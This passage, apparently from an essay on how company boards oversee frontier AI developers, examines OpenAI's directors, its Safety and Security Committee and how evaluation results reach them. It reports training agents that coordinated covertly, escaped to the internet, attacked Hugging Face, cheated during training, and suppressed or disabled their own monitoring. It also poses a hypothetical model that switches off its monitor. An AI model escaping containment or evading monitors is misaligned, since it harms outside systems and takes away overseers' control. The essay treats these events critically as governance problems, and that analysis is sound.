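- How long did the testers spend on instructions and tools for the model? Two days' work and two months' work can produce very different scores.
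- Why is the threshold 20 percent? Someone should be able to name a harm that is possible at 20 percent and not at 12.
- Did the team leave out any result because they thought it was an error?
- Could the model have recognised that it was in a test?

Once someone has written these questions down, any director can take them to a meeting. A committee could go further and require every such slide to state how many attempts were made, how many hours were spent on elicitation and how many of the failures a person had read. Collins similarly proposes a small addition to experimental reports in physics, which he thinks would help other laboratories repeat the results.

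The list of questions helps less with judging the answers. Suppose the head of evaluations replies that her team read 40 failed attempts and judged 35 of them to be genuine failures. A lay director can only note the numbers. An experienced evaluator might ask to see all 40 and notice that in several of the "genuine" failures the model would have succeeded with one small correction. The list also goes out of date, because a new kind of model can fail in ways that nobody has thought to ask about.

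### Appointing people who have done the work

A board can also appoint someone who already has hands-on research experience, and OpenAI has done so twice. OpenAI (2024) called Zico Kolter "an invaluable technical director" when it announced his appointment to its board that August. He headed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and in 2023 his team had developed automated ways to bypass language models' safeguards. If managers tell him that their safeguards work, he can draw on his own research to consider how someone might defeat them.

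Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), he led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He then founded a nonprofit research centre on the same problem. More recently he worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation says he helped evaluate frontier models there for abilities that matter to national security, so he has direct experience of the kind of test on the slide.

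The case for such appointments is strong. The committee can halt a release, and a member who can recognise a weak test is more likely to use that power on the right model. Executives are also less able to leave things out when a listener knows what to ask. The other directors can learn by listening. Sociologists of science use the term interactional expertise for the ability to discuss a field competently without being able to do the work, and people acquire it through long conversation with practitioners. That may be enough for most directors, provided that someone in the room knows the research well enough to discuss it with them.

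But skill goes out of date, and Christiano left OpenAI in 2021. Anthropic says its best model in March 2024 could do software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that two years later its best model could do tasks that take 12 hours. Testing a system that works alone for hours differs from testing one that answers a question. His government work kept him much closer to current practice, but the announcement of his appointment says that as a senior technical adviser he "will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations".

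This recusal applies to Christiano's government post, and the announcement mentions no limit on what he may do for OpenAI's committee. The recusal is a sensible protection against a conflict of interest, since a director of one developer should not be testing its competitors for the government. But it also means he gives up the work that kept his skill as an evaluator current and the chance to compare OpenAI's models with others firsthand.

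Kolter's other work probably does more to keep him up to date. When he was appointed, he was chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup. But such a startup may want to sell to OpenAI or its competitors, so the same role could also create a conflict of interest.

One or two experts also cannot cover every field. Both men come from machine learning. Judging whether a model really helps someone make a biological weapon partly requires people who have worked with dangerous microbes, and protecting a model's weights from theft requires security specialists. Tacit skill can be very narrow. The Western physicists who failed to repeat the sapphire measurement were experts in experimental physics, and many knew the Russian results well, but they lacked practice in one technique. A board cannot include an expert in every technique, and Gesser and colleagues point out that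 few people have both deep AI expertise and the qualifications to be a good director of a public company.

Other directors may still defer when the board has two experts, though the risk is probably smaller. Kolter and Christiano can disagree in front of their colleagues, who then have to think for themselves. When the two experts agree, a lay member will find it very hard to object, even if both have missed the same thing because they were trained in the same field.

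People with the right experience also tend to have a history with the industry. In the comments on Christiano's statement about joining the board, a critic with past ties to OpenAI argued that affiliation with the company had led safety researchers, Christiano included, to behave with less integrity. Christiano confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard agreement when he left, which included a promise not to disparage the company, and said that he holds no OpenAI equity. Other commenters defended his decision, and one trusted him to resign and publicly explain why if the role proved useless. He advised outsiders to judge OpenAI, like every developer, by behaviour and results they can verify, which does not require trusting him.

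### When AI systems do the research

Practitioners learn by doing the work, and people at Anthropic now do much less of it themselves. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The share of code is a weak measure of how much research is automated. As Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* explains, nobody knows how to convert that share into an increase in engineers' speed. Anthropic says counting lines of code overstates the gain.

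Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a broader measure that Anthropic published in September. Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records of its research and development, and graded the work on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, meaning Claude at least did large portions of the task under close direction. None was at AL5.

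These figures are Anthropic's, about its own product, and grading work from chat messages must involve much judgment. Even if the true share is half of what Anthropic reports, a director who asks the responsible researcher how a result came about may increasingly hear that Claude did the work.

Laboratories have long had knowledge that no single person holds. Taber (2013), reviewing a later book by Collins, explains that Collins places an important kind of tacit knowledge in a community rather than in its individual members. A board can draw on a community's knowledge by bringing the right people together, but if AI agents did the work, there may be no such people.

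There is some evidence that this has begun. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. One of its monitoring systems flags roughly 100,000 of their transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 to a person. People see more than these 50, because staff also look at what their own agents produce. But human review of code has already become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. One employee told Anthropic that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

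Another employee regretted that colleagues no longer ask each other for small favours, such as help with a script, because Claude is faster. This loss may matter because engineers who take every question to Claude have fewer occasions to pass on what they know, as Collins's laser builders did through visits and telephone calls.

However, people at Anthropic still decide what the work is for. In April 2026 the company described a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best expected performance, while two human researchers had closed about 23 percent in a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. People also reported that the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale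 models. On this evidence, people still make most of the judgments about what to do and which results to trust, but they are losing some of the detailed knowledge of how the work was done.

Some of that detail survives in the agents' transcripts, which makes it easier to recover than a physicist's feel for a suspension, because someone can go back and read them. The skill that produced the transcripts is in the model's weights, where nobody can simply read it. A director could ask Claude to explain its choices, but the answer might be wrong, just as a cyclist can be wrong about how they keep their balance. Asking the model makes its work easier to understand but harder to check, because the explanation comes from the system the board is trying to oversee. Before relying on a result, directors could ask which person can defend it without the model's help.

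## Models that change faster than boards meet

A result that someone can explain and defend today may be wrong by the next board meeting. The work of keeping a fact current has little to do with how difficult the fact is. Any director could understand the statement that OpenAI's controls kept certain agents off the internet during training, but by May 26, 2026, it was no longer true. The mathematics of a training method might take a director weeks to learn, but it will not have changed by the next quarter.

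A model's behaviour can change while the company is still training it. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI examined a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face. Complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents both became more frequent during the run, so an early test would have made the model look safer than it became.

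A model's behaviour can also change when the model itself stays the same. After the attack, OpenAI measured how readily a model tried to compromise the systems around it during a hacking test. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, adding the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold. A director who has seen the lower figure needs to know when staff run the same model without those protections, as they did in July.

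Rules go out of date too. OpenAI uses a document called the Preparedness Framework to decide when a model is safe enough to release. The framework calls for a review at least once a year, but in September 2026 Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025. A director who read it then would have found no mention of the Safety and Security Committee's power to stop a release, which had been agreed in October 2025. OpenAI had said in August that it would revise the document.

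### How old a director's information gets

Anthropic announced five models in the 111 days between June 9 and September 28, 2026. A board that meets every 90 days would have met once or twice in that time. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and its *Safety* news page dates the announcement of GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, to November 5. The same board might not have met between those two dates.

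Releases are the easier part of the problem because a company plans them and can convene its directors beforehand. The model that drove the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so it would not have appeared on any list of upcoming launches.

Boards meet more often when something goes wrong, but usually only after the trouble is visible. Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2015), in *The Changing Nature of Corporate Board Activity*, counted board and committee meetings at between 1,500 and 5,000 US companies a year from 1996 to 2010, and found that boards were more active at companies whose shares had done badly. A board gets no such warning of a dangerous change in an unreleased model.

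Suppose a board meets every 90 days and staff finish its papers 14 days before each meeting. The directors' information is 14 days old at the meeting and 104 days old just before the next one, with an average age of 59 days between meetings.

One measure of how far the models have advanced by then is the length of task that the best ones can complete, measured by how long it would take a person. If this length doubles every T days, it grows by a factor of 2^(d/T) in d days. The table gives this factor for several doubling times.

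| Doubling time | At the meeting (14 days) | On average (59 days) | Just before the next meeting (104 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 4 months | 1.08 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 3 months | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 1 month | 1.4 | 3.8 | 10.7 |

A doubling time of four months is a reasonable but rough estimate for recent models. Anthropic's figures of four minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours two years later imply a doubling about every 3.2 months. The newest measurements are the least certain because evaluators have few tasks long enough to test the best models. The calculation also assumes smooth progress, but a company's best model improves in jumps.

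Task length is also only a rough guide to danger. A model that can work for twice as long could be much more than twice as dangerous if the extra hours let it finish an attack it previously couldn't.

The last row reflects Christiano's warning that automating AI research could make capabilities accelerate very rapidly. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers to work on the next one. If he is right, a board that keeps the same meeting schedule could fall much further behind.

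When the board votes, its information is only about two weeks old, and at a four-month doubling time the models have hardly changed since. Most of the risk comes between meetings, when managers make decisions within limits that the directors set for an earlier model.

### From the first message to the discovery

In the Hugging Face incident, about ten weeks passed from the first message between agents to OpenAI's discovery of the attack. The dates below come from OpenAI. The last column adds the same 14 days for preparing board papers, to show when directors could first have read about each event.

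| Date in 2026 | What happened | Earliest meeting with the event in its papers |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | None, as nobody is known to have noticed |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time an internal team sees some of this activity | June 9 |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace the activity to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | July 11 |
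| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that someone has taken administrator control of an internal service; OpenAI takes it offline | July 19 |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | July 21 |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board | None, as nobody is known to have noticed |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | None, as OpenAI does not yet know |
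| July 19–20 | After a new alert, OpenAI stops the tests and connects its agents to the attack | August 3 |

Only the May observation could have reached a quarterly board in its papers before the attack began on July 11, and only if the board met between June 9 and July 10. That window covers 32 days out of 90, so the board had about a one-in-three chance of seeing the observation in time. The June 27 alert would have come a day too late for the papers of a meeting on July 10, the last possible date.

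An executive could have given the directors more recent news in person, but only if the executive knew it. Responders had identified the message board on June 27. Eight days later, by OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that it existed, so even daily briefings from them would not have told the directors about it.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer, to find out whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's own data.

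OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The account of May and June comes largely from OpenAI itself, because it asked the outside investigators to examine only July 7 to 13 (Fortune, 2026).

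The public does not know what the Safety and Security Committee knew before the attack. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures to contain the agents. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on July 21, it said it was regularly briefing the committee on the new controls and their impact. That statement covers only the period after the discovery. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The case may reveal more about what directors knew.

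### Keeping directors current between meetings

The simplest remedy is to report more often. If the board met monthly and papers still took 14 days, the directors' information would be 29 days old on average and 44 at worst. A weekly report that staff finish two days before sending would cut this to about 5 days on average and 9 at worst. At a four-month doubling time, models improve by only about 5 percent in 9 days.

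But a weekly report is only as current as its author's knowledge, and one written at the end of May might well have left out the message board. Directors would also have to read about 50 reports a year on top of their other jobs, and most would contain nothing they needed to act on.

A company can instead list events that staff must report to directors at once. A rule covering any unauthorised access to the internet would have required a report on May 26, 46 days before the attack. OpenAI is developing such triggers for its own staff. The triggers include agents getting round their boundaries or coordinating without permission. OpenAI also plans to decide who may pause the work. The published outline covers internal teams and sets no deadline for telling the committee.

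OpenAI can now detect such events quickly. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that when OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitoring system, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, which is too little time for most boards to arrange a meeting but enough for a telephone call. The replay was an easy test, since OpenAI already knew what the agents had done. In September, however, the system flagged a live escape within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

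Someone still has to judge what an alert means. The monitoring tool worked on June 27, and staff investigated its alert before deciding the test could continue. A strict rule would take this judgment away from the person on call and give it to directors, who know less about the system. If California's count is right, directors would have received up to 80 such calls and would have had to recognise the serious ones. A list of triggers also covers only the kinds of behaviour somebody has already imagined.

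A small committee can respond faster than a full board. The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could hold a call within hours, but the committee's power over internal work is less clear than its power to halt a release. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a safety and security decision. It is therefore uncertain whether the committee could have stopped a hacking test on a model that nobody planned to release. Its members are also part-time, and there is no public evidence that they have their own staff.

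Research on ordinary boards gives another reason for caution. Adams and colleagues measured board activity by counting each director at each meeting. Committees carried out 36 percent of this activity before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and 47 percent afterwards. Companies with more active boards tended to have a lower Tobin's Q, mainly when they delegated more to committees, and particularly when independent directors had less contact with insiders.

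The draft is marked "very preliminary", and boards also meet more when a company is already in trouble. Adams and colleagues tried to correct for this by using the directors' activity on other boards, but more active directors may differ in other ways. Still, their suggested explanation is plausible. A committee of outsiders can meet often and learn little if the people who know what happened do not attend. OpenAI's committee could reduce this problem by hearing directly from the staff who respond to alerts. The other directors would then depend on the committee, and their information would be even older.

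### Slowing the work

A company can also keep its directors' information current by changing its models more slowly. OpenAI did this several times after the attack. By July 23 it had shut down the work that used the family of models involved, and on July 25 it stopped all training of the main model and the models derived from it.

In August OpenAI found that Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, and required stricter security for work on it. According to Not For Private Gain, a significant number of tasks stayed paused until they met the new standard. OpenAI also announced on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models meant for release. It restarted its largest training run on August 28.

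The September pause was broader. After a model in training escaped to the internet, OpenAI stopped the run. By September 25 it had said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to this escape, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. That November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* discussed this decision and pauses in internal training.

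In the earlier example, a four-week pause between two quarterly meetings would reduce the worst-case change from a factor of 1.8 to about 1.5. The larger benefit is time for researchers to investigate questions nobody can yet answer.

Pauses are expensive, and competitors may keep going. OpenAI announced its pauses as company decisions, so they are weak evidence that its directors could impose one against the managers' wishes. The company also has to find everything it wants to stop. On July 29, six days after the first shutdown, OpenAI found another version of the July model still in use. In November it introduced Control Room, which it describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

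A pause also has to last long enough for someone to find out what went wrong. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on July 5 and rebuilt it. It resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

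## Internal evaluations that are not published, and what reaches the board

A pause gives researchers time to find out what went wrong, but directors learn the answer only if somebody tells them. Much of what a developer knows about its models comes from internal evaluations, which are tests it runs itself, and it publishes only some of the results. At OpenAI, where lawsuits have made a good deal of internal history public, the board knew about some of the things the public could not see, though critics sometimes assume that boards are told about none of them.

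### Four kinds of missing result

A company can tell its board about something without making it public. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of employees' discussions about the company's technology. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that executives had told the staff and the board about the breach but had not announced it publicly.

Managers can also fail to inform the board, whether or not they mean to. Around the end of 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the model's release, without approval from a safety board that it ran jointly with OpenAI. Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI's directors then had a six-hour board meeting in which no executive mentioned the test. One director heard about it from an employee in the hallway on the way out.

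Sometimes the board receives a result only in a summary that obscures it. "The model met all release criteria" is true whether the model passed every test easily or passed the most important one by a single point.

Some evaluations are never run. Florida alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI gave GPT-4o, released in May 2024, one week of evaluation instead of the months it needed. The state claims that OpenAI wanted to launch a day before Google and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. No court has tested these claims. When the Washington Post reported on the launch in 2024, OpenAI said it had not cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

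| What happened to the result | Who knows it | What a director can do |
|---|---|---|
| The company kept it from the public | Staff and the board | Get someone outside to check it |
| Managers kept it from the board | Some of the staff | Talk to staff, and ask for a full list of tests |
| A summary buried it | The summary's author, and whoever reads the full results | Read the full results, or have someone read them |
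| Nobody ran the test | Nobody | Order the test |

If the board papers for a release do not mention whether the model can copy itself to another computer, the staff may have tested this and left the result out, put it in an appendix, or never tested it. Only in the last case do the staff know as little as the director, but a director often cannot tell which case applies. Asking would settle the matter in a minute, if the director thinks to ask.

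### Results that nobody outside has checked

Even if managers hide nothing and a director may read every file, unpublished evaluations make the director's work harder because nobody else has checked them.

An unpublished evaluation can be as doubtful as a disputed published result but show no sign of it, because no rival laboratory has tried it, no journal has sent it to referees and no analyst has compared it with anything. By contrast, when the Moscow physicists published their sapphire measurements, laboratories elsewhere tried to repeat them, failed, and argued about why. A director reading about them in 1999 would have known that the result was in dispute without understanding any of the physics.

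Suppose a company gives its model 200 questions about dangerous viruses and marks 110 answers correct, a score of 55 percent. The company will not release a model that scores above 65 percent. But the answer key is wrong on 30 questions that the model got right, so the true score is 70 percent. A director who reads the whole report will see only the 55 percent score. A rival laboratory that ran the same questions on its own model would soon notice that correct answers were being marked wrong, and would readily point this out.

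Publication also lets a director compare results across companies. Without other companies' figures, it is hard to tell whether 55 percent is alarming or typical of recent models. Managers who expect outsiders to read a result also have a reason to check it themselves first, which is close to what Armstrong and colleagues argued about public statements at ordinary companies.

Publishing every evaluation in full could be dangerous. The full record of a hacking test may contain working attacks, and a biology test can give readers the knowledge it tests for. Publication also doesn't guarantee that anyone competent will read the results. A company can get part of the benefit of publication by showing results in confidence to a few independent outsiders, though fewer people will see them and the company will usually have chosen those people.

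Pressure to be open is also weakest for internal models, where directors most need help. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and with European rules. Not For Private Gain points out that this framework largely concerns models deployed outside the company, while the older Preparedness Framework also covers models that OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the newer, narrower framework. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal model.

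### From the evaluator to the full board

A result usually passes through several people before it reaches a director. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tasks an internal Safety Advisory Group with judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The group works from technical teams' reports and makes recommendations to the chief executive or their designee, who decides. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can then review the decision.

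In a hypothetical test, evaluators check 400 times whether a new model will switch off the software that monitors it. The model does so in 6 runs. It had administrator tools in 20 of the 400 runs, and 5 of the 6 cases occurred in those 20. Customers will also be able to give the model these tools.

| Handover | What the recipient hears | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator to team lead | 6 of 400 runs, 5 of them with administrator tools | Runs that the evaluator threw out as faulty |
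| Team lead to safety group | The model switched off its monitor in 1.5 percent of runs | The rate with administrator tools, which is 25 percent |
| Safety group to executive | Low rate; safeguards sufficient | The figure, and any disagreement in the group |
| Executive to committee | The safety group recommends release | The reasons |
| Committee to full board | The committee reviewed the release and did not object | The questions its members asked |

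Internal evaluation results lose detail on their way to the board, even though nobody in the chain lies. The team lead has to fit thirty results on a page, so they give the average for each. The safety group has to make a recommendation, so it turns a number into a judgment. By the fourth handover, the report no longer contains the details a director would need to raise an objection.

If each of the five people passes on 90 percent of the important warnings they receive, about 59 percent (0.9⁵) reach the full board. The 90 percent figure is invented, and people do better with obviously frightening warnings. They probably do worse with results that make their own work look bad or would delay a release their bonus depends on.

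Cutting out the people between the evaluator and the board would create its own problem, because they also filter out things the board should not have to read, such as tests that failed because a server was down. Directors are badly placed to do that filtering themselves. It may be better to attach the original result to each summary, so that a committee member puzzled by "low rate" can find the 25 percent on the evaluator's page.

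Information can also be lost before an evaluator sees it, so even an honest evaluator cannot report it. OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors of models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", referring to the attack on Hugging Face. In early October 2026 it reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press story *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

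Bad internal results sometimes reach someone who can stop a release. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra that September because of concerns raised by its own researchers. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour. The directors' role in the decision is not public.

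### What OpenAI's directors heard in 2022 and 2023

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was then on the board, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that nobody had told the directors in advance and that they learned of the launch on Twitter.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board a year after the launch, responded in The Economist that same month. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

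Both accounts can be true. Staff who expected a minor release of an old model had no obvious reason to brief the board. But whoever decides what directors hear has to predict what will matter, and in this case the prediction was badly wrong. If managers had been required to email the board about every public release, they would not have had to predict which ones mattered.

Hagey reported that Altman told directors the joint safety board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one.

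The best-known dispute is about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced on November 6, 2023. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model did not need to go before the joint safety board. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who denied saying so. Piedmont Exedra reported that when Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI came to trial in 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none.

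Altman may have misremembered a conversation or heard something from a different lawyer. He may also have lied. The public evidence is not enough to tell which, and Molo was being paid to argue for one of these explanations.

The episode does show that some checks take little effort. Toner needed a set of documents, Murati needed one answer from one lawyer, and neither check required any knowledge of machine learning. It was harder to work out that these statements, among the hundreds a director hears, were the ones to check.

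Doubt about the chief executive gives directors much more to check. Suppose a year's board papers contain 50 statements that directors cannot verify for themselves. If managers get 99 percent of them right, the directors can expect one error every two years and may reasonably let it go. If managers get 90 percent right, there are five errors a year, and because nobody knows which five, the directors need all 50 checked.

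By late 2023 several directors thought they were in the second position. Tasha McCauley, who had joined the board in 2018, said in a video deposition played at the trial that the nonprofit's structure required its leaders to keep the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she testified. She described resistance to oversight, lies, and a culture in which others had begun to copy them.

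Some of the board's evidence came from inside management. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, wrote a memo of about 52 pages accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, and sent it to the independent directors as a disappearing email. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had feared that Altman would make the discussion disappear if he heard of it. He also said that most of the material came from Murati, and that he had not checked some of it with the other people concerned.

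The directors now had information that had not come through the chief executive, but they could not check the memo's claims widely without alerting him. On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Altman. He was reinstated within five days because staff threatened to leave, and Toner and McCauley left the board. Secrecy had protected the directors' sources, but it left them little to show employees who asked what Altman had done. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of calls in which Altman and Brockman told employees there had been "an evil coup".

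### The review, the later board and the jury

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings but no full report. The firm had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. It found that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and was within the old board's discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also concluded that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It criticised the old board for moving too fast, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

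Taylor and Summers relied on the review when they rejected Toner and McCauley's criticisms. They added that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact with the company.

The review and Toner's account disagree about the reasons for the dismissal, but they contradict each other less than many readers thought. A board can dismiss a chief executive because it cannot rely on what he tells it about safety procedures, even if it doesn't believe any product is dangerous. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, made a similar point at the trial. Asked to assume that Molo's version of the GPT-4 Turbo episode was true, he said no board could accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

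The later directors' praise for Altman is also evidence, and they were closer to him than any outside critic. But it is weak evidence on this question, because someone who skilfully withholds a fact seems forthcoming to people who don't know it, just as someone who withholds nothing does.

Altman defended himself in court as an "honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Asked whether business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, he answered, "I have heard people say that" (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). The jury sided with him, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). The claims concerned OpenAI's charitable mission, and the judge had told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*), so I would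 not read the verdict as a finding on what Altman told his directors about GPT-4 Turbo.

### What the committee has managed to find out

The same trial produced the best evidence that OpenAI's directors now get useful information. Zico Kolter testified that the SSC had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for data had caused many other delays, and that nobody at the company had pushed back.

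The informal delays may be more revealing, because committee members can ask for missing data only if they read the papers closely enough to notice that it is missing. That takes much more involvement than learning about a product on Twitter.

It is hard to judge how much more this shows, because Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long, or how many it let through. The lack of pushback could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that the delays were too short to matter to them. The reviews he described were also final reviews, which happen before a release. He testified on May 12. It later emerged that an agent in training had left the first known message for other agents that same day, which a release review would not have found.

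Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, described the company at the trial as "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety", and the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. *Not For Private Gain* finds this worrying because the committee that oversees safety belongs to the nonprofit. Taylor had been asked whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers, so he may have meant only that it does not. Even that matters, because part-time directors without researchers can ask for more data but will struggle to produce any themselves.

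### Employees who go around management

The hallway conversation about India took no effort from the board and revealed something that six hours of presentations had not. But an employee who informs the board this way takes a risk, and people at OpenAI are likely to think of Leopold Aschenbrenner's case.

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written a memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its models or methods. Colleagues and some leaders found it helpful. After a serious security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members, who pressed management about security. Human resources then gave him a formal warning for sharing it with the board. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, officially for leaking a document to outside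 researchers. He said the company told him the memo was why it dismissed him instead of giving him another warning.

OpenAI disputes this. It told the New York Times that the concerns he raised, including with the board, did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with how he had described its security. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. But if his account of the warning is accurate, the channel worked only once, because the directors received the memo and acted on it, but everyone else at the company learned that they might lose their jobs for sending another.

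A board that protects people who raise concerns can still hear fewer warnings if the company employs fewer people to look for problems. Rosie Campbell told the jury that at the end of 2024 OpenAI dissolved her team, which studied the risks of very advanced AI. She looked for a similar job at the company, did not find one and left.

Staff do still speak up. The New York Times reported in 2026 that employees' warnings had gone unheeded, and *Not For Private Gain* quotes an OpenAI employee who said after the Hugging Face attack that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which a director would have wanted to know in June.

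California's SB 53 now requires large developers to let employees who work on catastrophic risk report serious dangers anonymously, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to show it to that person. An employee's warning can therefore reach the board without a chance meeting in a hallway, and managers cannot lawfully withhold it for a year. But a quarter is longer than the roughly two months in which OpenAI's agents went from a first note to an attack, and the law does not help when an employee sees something odd but does not realise it is dangerous.

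After the attack, on September 16, OpenAI published its own framework for disclosing incidents in which its models misbehave. It said it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. The framework is meant for the public, but it would also help directors. It reduces some of the guesswork that failed with ChatGPT, and directors could compare each disclosure with their own papers. If the committee had never heard of a disclosed incident, it would know there was a fault in the reporting it receives.

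### What California alleges

Two months later, on November 16, 2026, California sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had by then publicly reported 27 such incidents. These allegations have not been tested in court, and losing control of an agent does not necessarily mean that it carried out a successful attack.

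If the figures are right, about two thirds of the incidents were unpublished, but this does not show that anyone kept them from the board. They may have been minor, or staff may have found them only while searching old records for the investigators. A committee member could find out by asking for the list of 80 and marking the ones the committee had already heard of.

The state also alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Either may be enough for a court, but directors would need to fix the two failures differently. If staff ignored the signs, somebody knew about them, and a better reporting line could have informed the board. If staff missed them, there was nothing to report, and the board would have needed to fund better monitoring.

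The allegation that "OpenAI" acted knowingly does not establish what any director knew. The complaint uses that name for the Foundation and the company together, and a company can count as knowing something that an engineer knows and no director does. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Detrow and Myrow, 2026) reports that Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, thinks the exchange of documents before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. If the parties don't settle first, board minutes and committee papers would be the obvious place to look for what directors knew.

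OpenAI says that California is singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found. It denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the Attorney General's office several times and found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face incident. The state disagrees, and points to an agent that allegedly hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. The dispute is partly about what counts as severe, which matters to directors because if managers report only severe incidents to the board, whoever defines "severe" decides which incidents the board hears about.

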